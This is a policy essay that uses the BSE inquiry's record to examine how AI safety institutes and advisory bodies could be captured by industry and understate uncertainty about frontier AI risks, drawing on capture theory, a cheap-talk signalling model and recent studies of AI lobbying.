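# How captured regulators communicate uncertainty about frontier AI risks: lessons from the BSE inquiry

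## BSE, regulatory capture and the bodies that advise on AI

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease of cattle that government vets in England first identified in 1986. People can catch it, most probably by eating infected beef products, and the human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), is also fatal. For most of the decade before anyone knew that people could catch it, British ministers and officials told the public that beef was safe to eat. A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, later examined their papers to find out how this had happened. Its report, published in October 2000, is among the fullest records of how a government handles a danger it can neither confirm nor rule out.

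Governments now face a similar problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several have set up bodies to test these models and advise on their risks, and some of those bodies work closely with the companies whose products they examine. If that closeness biases what they say, the bias may well appear first in how they describe what they do not know, because outsiders can check figures but may never notice that a doubt has been left out.

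### From the first cow to the inquiry

Pathologists at the Central Veterinary Laboratory recognised BSE as a new disease in late 1986. The laboratory belonged to the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF), which both supported farming and protected food consumers. BSE belongs to a family of diseases that leave microscopic holes in the brain and take years or decades to produce symptoms. Until then, the only common member of the family was scrapie, a disease of sheep. Epidemiologists soon traced the spread of BSE to meat and bonemeal, a feed made from animal remains, and proposed that the first cows had caught scrapie from ground-up sheep.

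This idea was comforting. The bacteriologist Hugh Pennington, reviewing the inquiry's report for the London Review of Books, wrote that people had eaten sheep infected with scrapie for at least two hundred years, and that detailed studies had found no link between scrapie and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the rare human illness that resembles it.

MAFF told the Chief Medical Officer, the government's most senior doctor, about BSE in March 1988, more than a year after its own pathologists began writing minutes about the disease. That June an expert group led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, the Southwood Working Party, began to meet. It reported in February 1989 that the risk to humans appeared remote, but warned that it had little evidence. In November 1989 the government banned specified bovine offal (SBO), the cattle tissues most likely to carry infection, such as brain and spinal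 cord, from human food.

In May 1990, a domestic cat was reported to have a disease of the same type, which scientists later showed to be BSE. People had lived alongside scrapie for centuries without any sign that it infected them, but BSE had spread to a new host within a few years of its discovery. Two microbiologists at Leeds University, Richard Lacey and Stephen Dealler, argued publicly that a disease that could cross one species barrier might cross another. By this time the government had a standing expert committee on the disease, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC). Official statements that beef was safe continued for almost six more years.

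On 20 March 1996 ministers announced that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease had appeared, and that its victims had probably caught it from BSE before the precautionary rules came in. By October 2000, when the BSE Inquiry published its *Findings and Conclusions*, more than 80 people, most of them young, had died or were thought to be dying of the disease.

The death toll has roughly doubled since then. By 10 February 2025, the National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit (2025) had recorded 178 deaths from vCJD in the UK, 123 confirmed by examining brain tissue and 55 classed as probable. No known patient was still alive, and the unit's yearly figures show no vCJD deaths from 2018 onwards. Maddox (2025) put the worldwide total at 233. The United States and Canada had six between them, and investigators believe all six people were infected elsewhere. BSE also killed more than 180,000 British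 cattle or led to their slaughter.

The total of 178 is far smaller than many people feared in 2000, but officials could not have known that at the time. Every vCJD patient up to then had carried the same variant of one gene, which about 40 per cent of the British population shares. Pennington pointed out that the other 60 per cent might be resistant or might simply take longer to fall ill, and nobody knew which.

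### How the inquiry worked and what it left out

The government announced the inquiry in December 1997 and set it up the following month. Phillips sat with June Bridgeman, a former civil servant, and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a professor of medical genetics. They held 138 days of oral hearings and took evidence from more than 630 witnesses. They put the witness statements and transcripts online, which was unusual at the time. The government had planned for the inquiry to take a year, but it took more than twice that long. It cost £27 million and produced a 16-volume report.

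The record is so useful because the inquiry had the internal minutes and successive drafts, which often let a reader trace how a scientist's hedged statement became a minister's assurance. The inquiry also named the people it faulted. By the London Review of Books' count, it attributed 18 mistakes to medical doctors, 15 to vets, five to scientists, 17 to other civil servants and four to ministers. Nearly two thirds of the mistakes were therefore attributed to people with medical, veterinary or scientific training, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which honest experts give advice and politicians distort it.

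The BSE Inquiry's (2000) terms of reference limited its work in two ways. They covered events only up to 20 March 1996, so the inquiry did not judge the export bans and mass slaughter that followed the announcement, or how well the government repaired its advice afterwards. They also required the members to assess the response "taking into account the state of knowledge at the time". Under that test, an official who made a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong was not at fault. The rule is fair, and it gives the inquiry's criticisms more weight because they concern what people did with the knowledge they had.

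BSE is also a single case, and it drew an inquiry because it ended badly. No terms of reference could have removed that limit. Governments have presumably given many poorly supported reassurances that turned out to be correct, but those do not lead to inquiries with 138 days of hearings. The inquiry can therefore show how a warning got lost inside one administration, but not how often that happens or how much any one institutional arrangement is to blame.

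### Capture, sponsorship and two kinds of ignorance

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions or statements favour the interests of the industry it oversees over the public's. It can happen without bribery or bad faith. A regulator may depend on companies for information, or recruit from them and lose staff to them. Its officials may also spend so much time with an industry that they come to share its view of what counts as an overreaction. A regulator that talks to companies every day is not captured if it still rules against them when the evidence supports doing so.

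A sponsor department represents an industry's interests within government. MAFF was the sponsor department for farming and food, and it argued for farmers in Whitehall much as other ministries argued for their own sectors. Because it also had duties to consumers, critics suspected it of trading one group's interests against the other's. The inquiry rejected that charge for BSE policy but found it more persuasive for the communication of risk. The evidence for capture in the field's best-known example is therefore mixed.

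One more distinction does a lot of work in what follows. With a known risk, people have established that a hazard is real and have some idea how often it does harm. It is a different matter when they do not know whether the hazard exists at all. Some invented figures bring out the difference. Suppose that 50 million people eat a food which is known to kill one eater in a million each year. About 50 people will die annually, and everyone can plan on that basis. Now suppose instead that experts see a 1 per cent chance that the food can harm humans at all, and that if it can, it will kill one eater in 10,000. Each person's chance of dying is the same as before:

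0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

But the country's position is very different, because it has a 99 per cent chance of no deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 5,000. An official could truthfully call the risk "remote" in either case, and a listener could not tell which was meant. The right response also differs. If the doubt is about whether the hazard exists, a single good experiment might settle most of the question, and cheap precautions are worth taking while it runs.

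BSE in 1989 was a case of this second type. The reassuring argument was that BSE was scrapie in a new host, and that it had stayed as harmless to people as scrapie seemed to be. Neither claim was based on a direct test. According to the London Review of Books, one of the most important experiments on the first claim, feeding cattle with material from scrapie-infected sheep, did not begin until 1997, a year after the government had conceded that people were probably dying of the disease. The cat in 1990 was evidence against the second claim.

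### The bodies that advise on frontier AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in April 2023 as a government taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with over 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". Its staff mainly evaluate models, setting them tasks in areas such as hacking or biology to see what they can do, in some cases before the developer releases them.

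Its American counterpart also dates from November 2023. The Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". It tests models and works on technical standards under voluntary agreements with companies. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, put its early resources at $10 million and around a dozen staff, against some £100 million for the British institute. They also listed a lack of regulatory powers among the features shared by the British, American and Japanese institutes.

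The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and helps to enforce the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. From August 2026, the Act also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office. The panel can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model and ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but it cannot demand the information itself.

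Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a large group of researchers contributes to it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, and AISI provided the secretariat for both. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what might go wrong, but does not recommend policies.

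The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025, is the newest of these bodies. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write assessments for governments. Under the panel's mandate, their findings should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

Only the AI Office has statutory power to compel developers to act; the other bodies were created without it. MAFF, by contrast, could ban a feed or order the slaughter of a herd as well as issue statements. An institute without such powers has mainly its access and its publications. If an industry captured it, the damage would lie largely in what the institute said or left out.

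### Where the comparison breaks down

Time is the most obvious difference. Someone who ate infected beef in 1988 might not fall ill until the late 1990s, so for years officials could learn almost nothing from the absence of patients, however reassuring it looked. Research was slow for the same reason. Pennington recalled scrapie experiments that each took a year or more, with the mice sometimes dying of old age before the result came in.

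The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the best closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. Recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Advice that depends on a dangerous ability staying inside a handful of companies could therefore be out of date in half a year, whereas people were still citing the Southwood report seven years after its publication. But advisers can also get new evidence quickly, because evaluators can test a new model in days or weeks and repeat the tests on the next one. Some AI risks may still behave more like BSE, with harm that builds up unseen, and for those a few months without visible harm would be as little reassurance as they were in 1990.

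The industries also differ. Beef farming was long established, with many thousands of producers and a ministry that had looked after them for generations. Frontier AI comes from a few fast-growing companies, and governments are still working out which department should deal with them. The state's own laboratory discovered BSE, and the state was responsible for the early secrecy, whereas AI developers are usually the first to learn about a model and know the most about it.

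AI developers often publicise the dangers of their own products, and this is the hardest difference from the BSE case to interpret. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is hard to imagine the beef trade doing the same, since every alarm about BSE cost it sales. Some critics think the warnings help the companies by advertising the power of their products or by inviting rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Others think the warnings are sincere, and a company could both mean them and benefit from them.

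A captured AI institute might faithfully repeat developers' warnings about future models but say nothing about how little anyone knows about whether the safeguards on current models work. We therefore cannot assume that it would play down every danger, as the BSE case might suggest.

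## How to tell whether a regulator is captured

Researchers describe several ways an industry can influence what a regulator says. Each leaves different evidence, so a search that finds one may miss another.

### Routes of influence

Material reward is the most familiar route to capture. Officials who hope to work in the industry have a reason not to annoy it, as do politicians who need its donations. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on American AI policy. Some said that many AI companies were hiring lobbying firms with former congressional staff. This route is the easiest to trace because job moves and donations usually leave some public record.

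A regulator may also depend on the industry for its facts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's 2010 account of "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the volume of technical information they submit. Companies can gain a similar advantage by withholding information. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. For the AI institutes, withholding probably matters more than volume, because a body that tests models by voluntary agreement can report only on what companies let it see. Hiring people who could fill the gaps is hard because companies pay more. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, notes in a policy brief that secondments can build expertise but raise worries about the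 "revolving door" between government and industry.

The legal scholar James Kwak wrote in 2013 about "cultural capture" in financial regulation. Regulators may take on an industry's assumptions because they identify with its people, move in the same circles or look up to them. Such regulators believe what they tell the public, so cultural capture is very hard to distinguish from an honest opinion.

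Finally, an industry can influence which questions a regulator asks. Companies host workshops on which AI harms matter most, promote their own measures of safety, and steer discussion towards the engineering details they know best. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that debating companies on these terms was like arguing with the military about its own statistics. This influence can be hard to spot in a risk assessment, because a body may accurately answer every question it was asked and still leave out the largest doubt.

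Pressure on regulators can also come from outside industry. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that campaign groups can reshape how regulators understand a new technology, through repeated contact and by making some framings of a problem seem more legitimate than others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI threatens the economic interests of schools, lawyers, media companies and many others, any of whom might try to sway a central AI regulator. Pressure from these groups would tend to make a regulator overstate risks. Anyone checking a regulator's statements for bias should therefore look for both overstated and understated risks.

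### What would count as proof

Many people call a regulator captured when they mean only that it made a decision they dislike. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that observers use the word to explain almost any regulatory failure, often without examining the evidence carefully. Under their stricter definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, an accuser has to show what the public interest required, that the regulator consistently or repeatedly did something else that suited the industry, and that this happened "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

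People often disagree about what the public interest requires. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals. In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, Carpenter suggested deriving the public interest from the laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works best for an agency whose duties Congress has written down. It helps less with the British and American AI institutes, which ministers and officials set up.

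A narrower standard may be enough for statements about risk, namely that an official body should tell the public what it knows and how sure it is. People can agree on this even if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. An investigator can apply it by comparing the body's internal assessment with its public one, without deciding what the right policy would have been.

Showing that the industry caused the difference is usually the hardest part. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, America's first national railway regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected, not what the commission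 went on to do, but scholars and politicians have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

Carpenter and Moss make a similar complaint about statistical and economic arguments. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large firms that already met the workplace limit on cotton dust no longer pressed the government to change it. He presumed that they valued the rule because it raised costs for new competitors. Carpenter and Moss replied that the firms might have stopped because of inertia, public support for the rule or the difficulty of changing any American law.

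MAFF's dual role likewise made capture plausible but did not prove it, and the BSE Inquiry needed the internal papers to go further.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak when regulation serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm, and strong when the public would be better off without the regulation. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. An advisory body would be strongly captured if its advice left people worse informed than no advice at all. A weakly captured institute could still be worth having if readers knew which subjects to distrust it on.

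### How a warning can disappear without a lie

A small calculation shows how an industry's interests can change what a body says while its scientists' estimates stay the same. Suppose that officials must decide whether to warn the public about a possible danger. If they warn and there is no danger, the false alarm has a cost, A. If they stay silent and the danger is real, the false reassurance has a cost, R. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. The expected cost of warning is then (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of silence is p × R. Officials who want to keep the expected cost down should warn when

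p > A / (A + R).

Suppose regulators regard missing a real danger (R) as nine times as bad as raising a false alarm (A), so R is 9 and A is 1. They will warn whenever the probability of harm is above 1/10, or 10 per cent. Now suppose they worry more about the sales that companies would lose in a false alarm, and A rises to 4. The threshold becomes 4/13, or about 31 per cent. If their scientists put the probability of harm at 20 per cent, the regulators would have warned before but now say nothing, even though the scientific estimate is the same and nobody has lied.

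Only the ratio of A to R matters, so the threshold rises just as far if A stays at 1 and R falls to 2.25. This could easily happen with a slow disease, because an official might expect angry calls from companies within days of a false alarm but expect to retire before anyone discovers a missed danger.

A body that serves the public should count lost sales as real losses. If a fair count of everyone's losses gives an A of 4, silence at 20 per cent is the right decision. Silence is a sign of capture only if officials give the industry's losses more weight than equal losses to other people, and do so because of the industry's efforts. An outsider who sees only the silence cannot tell whether this has happened. The body could solve much of this problem by publishing the 20 per cent estimate whether or not it issued a warning, because people who weigh the losses differently could then decide for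 themselves.

### Why a biased adviser becomes vague

Regulators usually have to say something about a danger that is in the news, and bias can affect how precise they are. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel explained why in 1982 with a model of an adviser who knows more than the listener but wants a somewhat different outcome. In the model, the adviser loses nothing by talking, the listener cannot check what the adviser says, and both know about the bias.

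Let the true risk be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows this number, but the public does not and sets its response equal to its best estimate of the risk. The adviser wants the response to be 0.1 below the true risk. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the response it wants and the actual response.

Under these conditions the adviser cannot communicate exact figures. If the public took them at face value, an adviser who saw a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. The public knows about the bias, so it would add 0.1 to every report. The adviser would then report 0.4 and the public would add more, and soon the reports would give no information about the risk.

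Two broad messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7", can keep their meaning. The public responds to each with the middle of its range, 0.35 or 0.85. An adviser who sees a risk of 0.8 wants a response of 0.7. Honestly reporting "above 0.7" produces a response 0.15 higher than the adviser wants, while falsely reporting "below 0.7" produces one 0.35 lower. The adviser would prefer to understate the risk slightly, but the only available understatement is large, so the adviser tells the truth.

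The line between the two messages must fall at the risk where the adviser has no preference between them. With a bias of 0.1, that risk is 0.7, because the adviser then wants a response of 0.6, halfway between the public's responses to the two messages, 0.35 and 0.85. The reassuring message therefore covers 70 per cent of the range, and the public hears the same words whether the risk is 0.05 or 0.65. For a bias of b, the line falls at 0.5 + 2b, so with no bias two messages would split the range in the middle. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the reassuring message covers the whole range and the public learns nothing. A third message is possible only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

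The adviser's average loss across all possible risks is also higher, at about 0.041 compared with 0.01 if the public could rely on exact figures. Both the public and a mildly biased adviser would therefore do better if a binding rule required the adviser to publish exact estimates.

In the BSE case, the scientific advisers did not know the true risk, and much of the public may not have known that the advisers had any bias. A trusting public would believe the figure of 0.5 and respond too weakly. An official may also call a risk "remote" because they honestly have no more precise estimate. Vagueness becomes suspicious when officials have a more precise estimate in their files than the one they give the public.

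### The evidence on AI

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before any government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing such models. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through universities in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Wagner's concern, companies overwhelming officials with material, came up in only one. Experts in seven interviews mentioned the status of technology executives and engineers, but none suggested that AI regulators identified with the industry as Kwak believed financial regulators had.

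Most of these experts did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. The interviews show what well-placed people noticed two years ago. The interviewer showed them a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered, and this may have prompted some of the answers.

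Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and two researchers independently labelled each article. The final count was 249 instances, and 11 articles contained none.

The total depends heavily on how the team chose and labelled the articles. Twenty-five of the 100 articles came from a collection researchers had made of articles about regulation and capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of these, but in only 3 per cent of the other 75, which came from a systematic search and a sample of Reuters coverage. Before discussing their disagreements, the two labellers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure how much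 capture occurs or what causes it, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their count is better evidence that the press often reports attempts at influence and arguments that suit the industry, but it cannot show what regulators would have done without them.

In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 public comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten American federal agencies. They used language models to identify the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited less than every other group except private individuals, whereas one would expect them to cite the most if they were winning influence by overwhelming agencies with evidence. At equal length, comments from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations had between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments. Universities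 cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

Commenters also often cited their own work, and not only businesses did so. Just 38 of the 779 commenters made 55 per cent of these self-citations. They included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. That seems right for cited evidence, but their method would miss other forms of information capture. Wagner was concerned with volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. A company may also sway officials with unpublished figures or its own authority, neither of which counts as a citation. The data also exclude private meetings.

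The comments also don't show what the agencies did with them. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency referred to a comment, it had not changed the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, so a researcher who took each mention as a sign of influence would overestimate industry's power.

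These studies cover rules, lobbying and public argument. None compares an AI institute's private view of its own uncertainty with what it published. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that some analysts thought the institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. That suspicion is reasonable, but it is based on how close the institutes are to industry, and the analysts did not identify a statement that changed as a result.

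People who share this suspicion also favour opposite policies. Birhane and colleagues want stronger and more independent oversight of AI companies. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies are likely to shape any rules meant to constrain them, so lawmakers should rely mainly on long-standing general law and the courts. Carpenter and Moss had already noticed that people who casually claim capture often also demand that the regulation be abandoned. They thought the evidence favoured trying to limit capture instead.

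### Sincere belief

Officials may also reassure the public because they think the danger is small. The BSE Inquiry asked more than 270 witnesses whether they had changed their own diet because of the disease. If officials had called beef safe in public but stopped eating it at home, that would have given reason to suspect they doubted their own reassurances. The answers gave little support to that suspicion. The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied about BSE. It found that the government had believed the risk to people was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction.

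The diet question was clever, but it has limits. Witnesses were answering years later about private habits that the inquiry could hardly check. A person's diet also shows only what they think about their own risk. In the earlier example of a food that might kill 5,000 people or nobody, each eater's risk was tiny, so an official who knew all the figures might reasonably keep eating it. But if that official told the public only about the individual risk, people would not learn that thousands might die.

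The question also cannot rule out cultural capture. Officials who have absorbed an industry's outlook believe what they say, so they would have eaten the beef too. The answers are good evidence against deliberate deception, but much weaker evidence of where the officials' confidence came from.

Officials may also play down a risk because they fear the public will panic. They will then consider a false alarm very harmful, even if they have no sympathy for the industry. This raises A in the earlier calculation, and the 20 per cent risk still goes unmentioned. Companies benefit from the silence but did not cause it, so it is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, although the public is no better informed than if it were.

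One way to separate these explanations is to look at how officials treat new evidence. People who sincerely believe that a risk is small should become less sure when the evidence turns against them, as it did when a cat caught BSE in 1990. If officials accept a reassuring study at once but demand repeated confirmation of an alarming one, something other than the evidence is affecting their judgement. Fear of panic could have the same effect, so investigators also need to know who objected to earlier drafts, what they objected to, and whether officials removed a statement of doubt soon afterwards. It would also help to compare the officials' confidence with that of scientists who saw the same data but had no ties to the industry. If both groups were equally confident, an honest mistake becomes more likely.

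AI institutes test models from several companies and need some companies' cooperation more than others', which allows a comparison that the BSE investigators could not make. Suppose an institute had equally thin evidence about the safeguards on two models, one from a company that could withdraw the institute's access and one that anybody could download. If the institute repeatedly described the first company's safeguards with more confidence, an honest reading of the evidence would not explain the difference. Dependence on the company would be a plausible explanation, and the institute's drafts and correspondence could show whether the company had asked for the more confident wording.

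## Separating the adviser from the department that promotes the industry

MAFF represented farmers in government and also decided what to tell consumers about beef. Many people took BSE as proof that no department should do both, and Britain, Japan and the European Commission have since separated similar duties. The BSE Inquiry was less sure that the dual role had caused the harm. Its doubts matter for AI because the British, American and EU AI bodies are all organisationally close to officials whose job is to help the industry grow.

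### The inquiry's ruling on MAFF

The inquiry cleared MAFF of favouring producers over consumers in policy decisions such as what to ban from cattle feed and which animals to slaughter. In *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, Van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote the two conclusions they find hardest to accept, that ministers and officials were "anxious to act in the best interests of human health" and that MAFF had no policy of leaning towards farmers at the consumer's expense. The inquiry criticised some measures as late, badly designed or poorly enforced, but it thought the government had chosen broadly the right ones.

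The inquiry found the charge of a conflict of interest more convincing for public statements, where admitting any doubt could reduce farmers' sales. But it also noted that Department of Health officials, who were not responsible for farmers' interests, were just as eager to reassure the public, so the conflict cannot fully explain the reassurances.

Sir Michael Franklin, MAFF's most senior civil servant until 1987, argued for keeping the interests of farmers and consumers under one minister. His case has merit, because somebody has to weigh farmers' losses against the risk to consumers. If each side has its own department, ministers have to do that weighing in a meeting, where the stronger department may win. But the argument works much less well for advice than for decisions. A minister deciding whether to ban a product needs to know what the ban would cost, but that cost is irrelevant to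 a scientist's estimate of the chance that the product is infectious.

### How the Department of Health found out

A MAFF scientist later recalled that the Central Veterinary Laboratory put its staff under "strict confidentiality" in December 1986. In the first half of 1987 the ministry restricted information about the disease even within its own veterinary service.

Farmers were selling visibly sick cattle for human food when, in February 1988, MAFF officials recommended slaughtering these animals and compensating their owners, partly because they expected the government to be blamed if BSE turned out to infect people. The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, refused. Officials advised that ministers would need the Chief Medical Officer's support for leaving the cattle in the food chain. MAFF told him about the disease only after this advice, in March 1988. By van Zwanenberg and Millstone's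 count, this was 17 months after MAFF had first learned of it.

The ministry wanted an endorsement, but the Chief Medical Officer insisted on an outside expert group, which became the Southwood Working Party. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, the group told MAFF to take sick cattle out of the food chain and compensate the farmers. About 1,200 cases were known by then, and most of those animals had gone into human food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that removing them all would have cost about £1.5 million. MAFF had left sick cattle in the food chain for well over a year, but the policy lasted only about three months after a senior doctor in another department learned of it. This is the best evidence in the BSE record for bringing in a second department early.

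This history also weakens the inquiry's point about health officials. They had no farmers to please, but they came late to a subject on which MAFF employed most of the government's experts. IRGC (2018), a case study by the International Risk Governance Council, notes that MAFF controlled the State Veterinary Service and the Central Veterinary Laboratory. The Public Health Laboratory Service, which tracked new infections in people, might have offered an independent view, but MAFF and its allies kept it out of BSE policy. The Chief Medical Officer for Wales recalled a fear that involving it would be "tantamount to admitting the possibility of a human health risk". So the health department's reassurances were not really an independent test of what officials say when they have no industry to protect.

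### The case that the conflict drove policy

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone also reject the inquiry's ruling on policy. In their view, the government "covertly subordinated the protection of public health to the support of agricultural sales" while trying to keep public spending down. They rely mostly on documents that the inquiry collected.

In June 1988, MAFF banned farmers from feeding ruminant protein to cattle and sheep, but not to pigs and poultry. Officials had rejected a wider ban because pig and poultry feed was the main market for the renderers, the firms that turn carcasses into meal. The Chief Veterinary Officer, Keith Meldrum, admitted privately that nobody knew whether pigs could catch the disease. For the next six years or so, infected material meant for other animals kept getting into cattle feed, which greatly prolonged the epidemic. British exports of meat and bonemeal to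 the rest of the European Community also doubled, from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 in 1989, and Britain refused the European Commission's request to stop exporting the feed.

The same preference appears in the ban on specified bovine offal. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, officials banned tissues that slaughterhouses could remove easily and that had little commercial value. They left out liver, which probably carried lower levels of infection but sold well. They also exempted calves under six months old, because removing their spinal cords would have raised slaughterhouse costs.

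In February 1990 the Institute of Environmental Health Officers, whose members enforced the rules in slaughterhouses, warned that workers who removed the brain from a cattle head before cutting off the meat would contaminate that meat. Removing the meat first was a cheap and simple remedy. Ministers had qualms about the existing practice, but their officials talked them out of a new rule. A senior official wrote that changing the regulations would "fuel debate on BSE generally" and lead to demands for a ban on splitting the spine, with "grave consequences for the industry and for the export trade".

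That memo makes it hard for the inquiry to keep policy and communication apart. Once ministers had told people that beef was safe, every cheap precaution raised the question of why it was necessary. Officials rejected some precautions for that reason, not because of their cost. If MAFF's conflict of interest made it too eager to reassure, as the inquiry partly accepted, the conflict affected policy too, even if nobody decided to put farmers first.

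Other documents fit the theory less well. MacGregor's private secretary recorded the minister's reasons for refusing to pay for slaughtering sick cattle. MacGregor wanted to know what savings would cover the cost, and he worried that sugar beet growers, whose request for compensation the government had publicly rejected, would ask again. He also thought the policy would make exports harder. The last reason plainly concerns the beef trade, but the first two are about public money, and a minister trying to favour farmers would be unlikely to refuse them compensation.

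The food industry did not have a single interest either, and parts of it were more cautious than their ministry over the offal ban. Ministers finally introduced the ban partly because pet food companies and makers of meat products had told MAFF they would remove the offal from their own products, and ministers did not want the companies to upstage them.

Sir Richard Southwood, who had dealt with MAFF directly, sided more with its critics, and in *'Too secret...too late'* he judged the ministry "too optimistic and too inclined to take a 'soft' line with industry". He recalled that the feed ban was initially meant to last only six months, and that his group had to press MAFF to make it indefinite. Southwood was defending his own record, since the inquiry had also examined his working party's advice. But he was fair to the officials too, asking how much blame they would have faced if they had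 destroyed the beef trade in the 1980s and BSE had then proved harmless.

### Fact and judgement in the dispute

The two sides agree on most of what happened, including the secrecy, the late call to the Chief Medical Officer and MAFF's dual role. Their one factual disagreement is whether MAFF would have decided differently if it had not been responsible for farming. The head-meat memo suggests that it would have done so on head meat. The answer is less clear for the feed ban, because any government would have hesitated to wipe out the renderers' main market on the evidence available in 1988.

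Much of the rest is a matter of judgement. The inquiry asked whether officials had acted reasonably given what they knew, while van Zwanenberg and Millstone asked whether they had been precautionary, which is a much stricter test. The inquiry also ruled on whether MAFF had a *policy* of favouring producers. A ministry without such a policy can still give producers the benefit of the doubt in one decision after another, and that seems the best reading of these papers.

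Carpenter and Moss would probably not call MAFF's protection of the beef trade capture, since their definition requires the industry itself to have brought it about. Most of the documents that van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote show MAFF officials anticipating what would hurt the trade, without anyone from the trade asking them to. A sponsor department does this as part of its job, which is the reason for moving the advisers elsewhere.

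Moving the advisers to another department might not remove the pressure, though. A commentator in The Independent doubted whether Lord Phillips and his colleagues had "quite grasped the politics of agriculture". The commentator pointed out that farmers had long been a key constituency of the governing Conservative party, and ministers in any department would have known that.

### What happened when governments split the roles

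Van Zwanenberg and Millstone write that governments which put food safety and support for the industry in one institution, as Ireland did, generally took fewer precautions against BSE than those which divided them, as Austria did. The pattern fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because Ireland exports most of its beef and so had far more to lose from a scare than Austria, whichever institution handled food safety.

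The European Commission is a more useful case because it changed its own structure. Before the reforms, its farming and single market departments handled most BSE policy. The Commission did not insist on a Europe-wide ban on feeding meat and bonemeal to ruminants until 1994, six years after the British ban. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 1997 that the Commission had consistently put the single market ahead of public and animal health. The Commission then moved scientific advice to its health and consumer protection department, and moved regulation there too in 2000.

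Britain went further and created a new body, the Food Standards Agency (FSA). At a conference on the plan, Millstone blamed the "flawed regime" rather than the individuals who worked in it (Champness, *MAFFs role fatally flawed*). Anyone who expects much from a reorganisation has to share that view. The FSA opened in April 2000 with no minister in charge of it. It answers to Parliament through health ministers, and its founding Act gives it the job of protecting consumers and lets it publish its advice. The government abolished MAFF a year after the FSA opened.

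Early assessments of the agency were favourable, though it was too soon to judge. Just Food, a trade publication, wrote soon after the inquiry that the agency was giving "independent and straightforward advice" that had not been available before. In 2005 Baroness Dean's independent review still found that most of those it consulted valued the agency's independence, though some thought it had favoured genetically modified food and opposed organic food. Those complaints suggest that leaving the farming ministry had not freed the agency from suspicions of bias.

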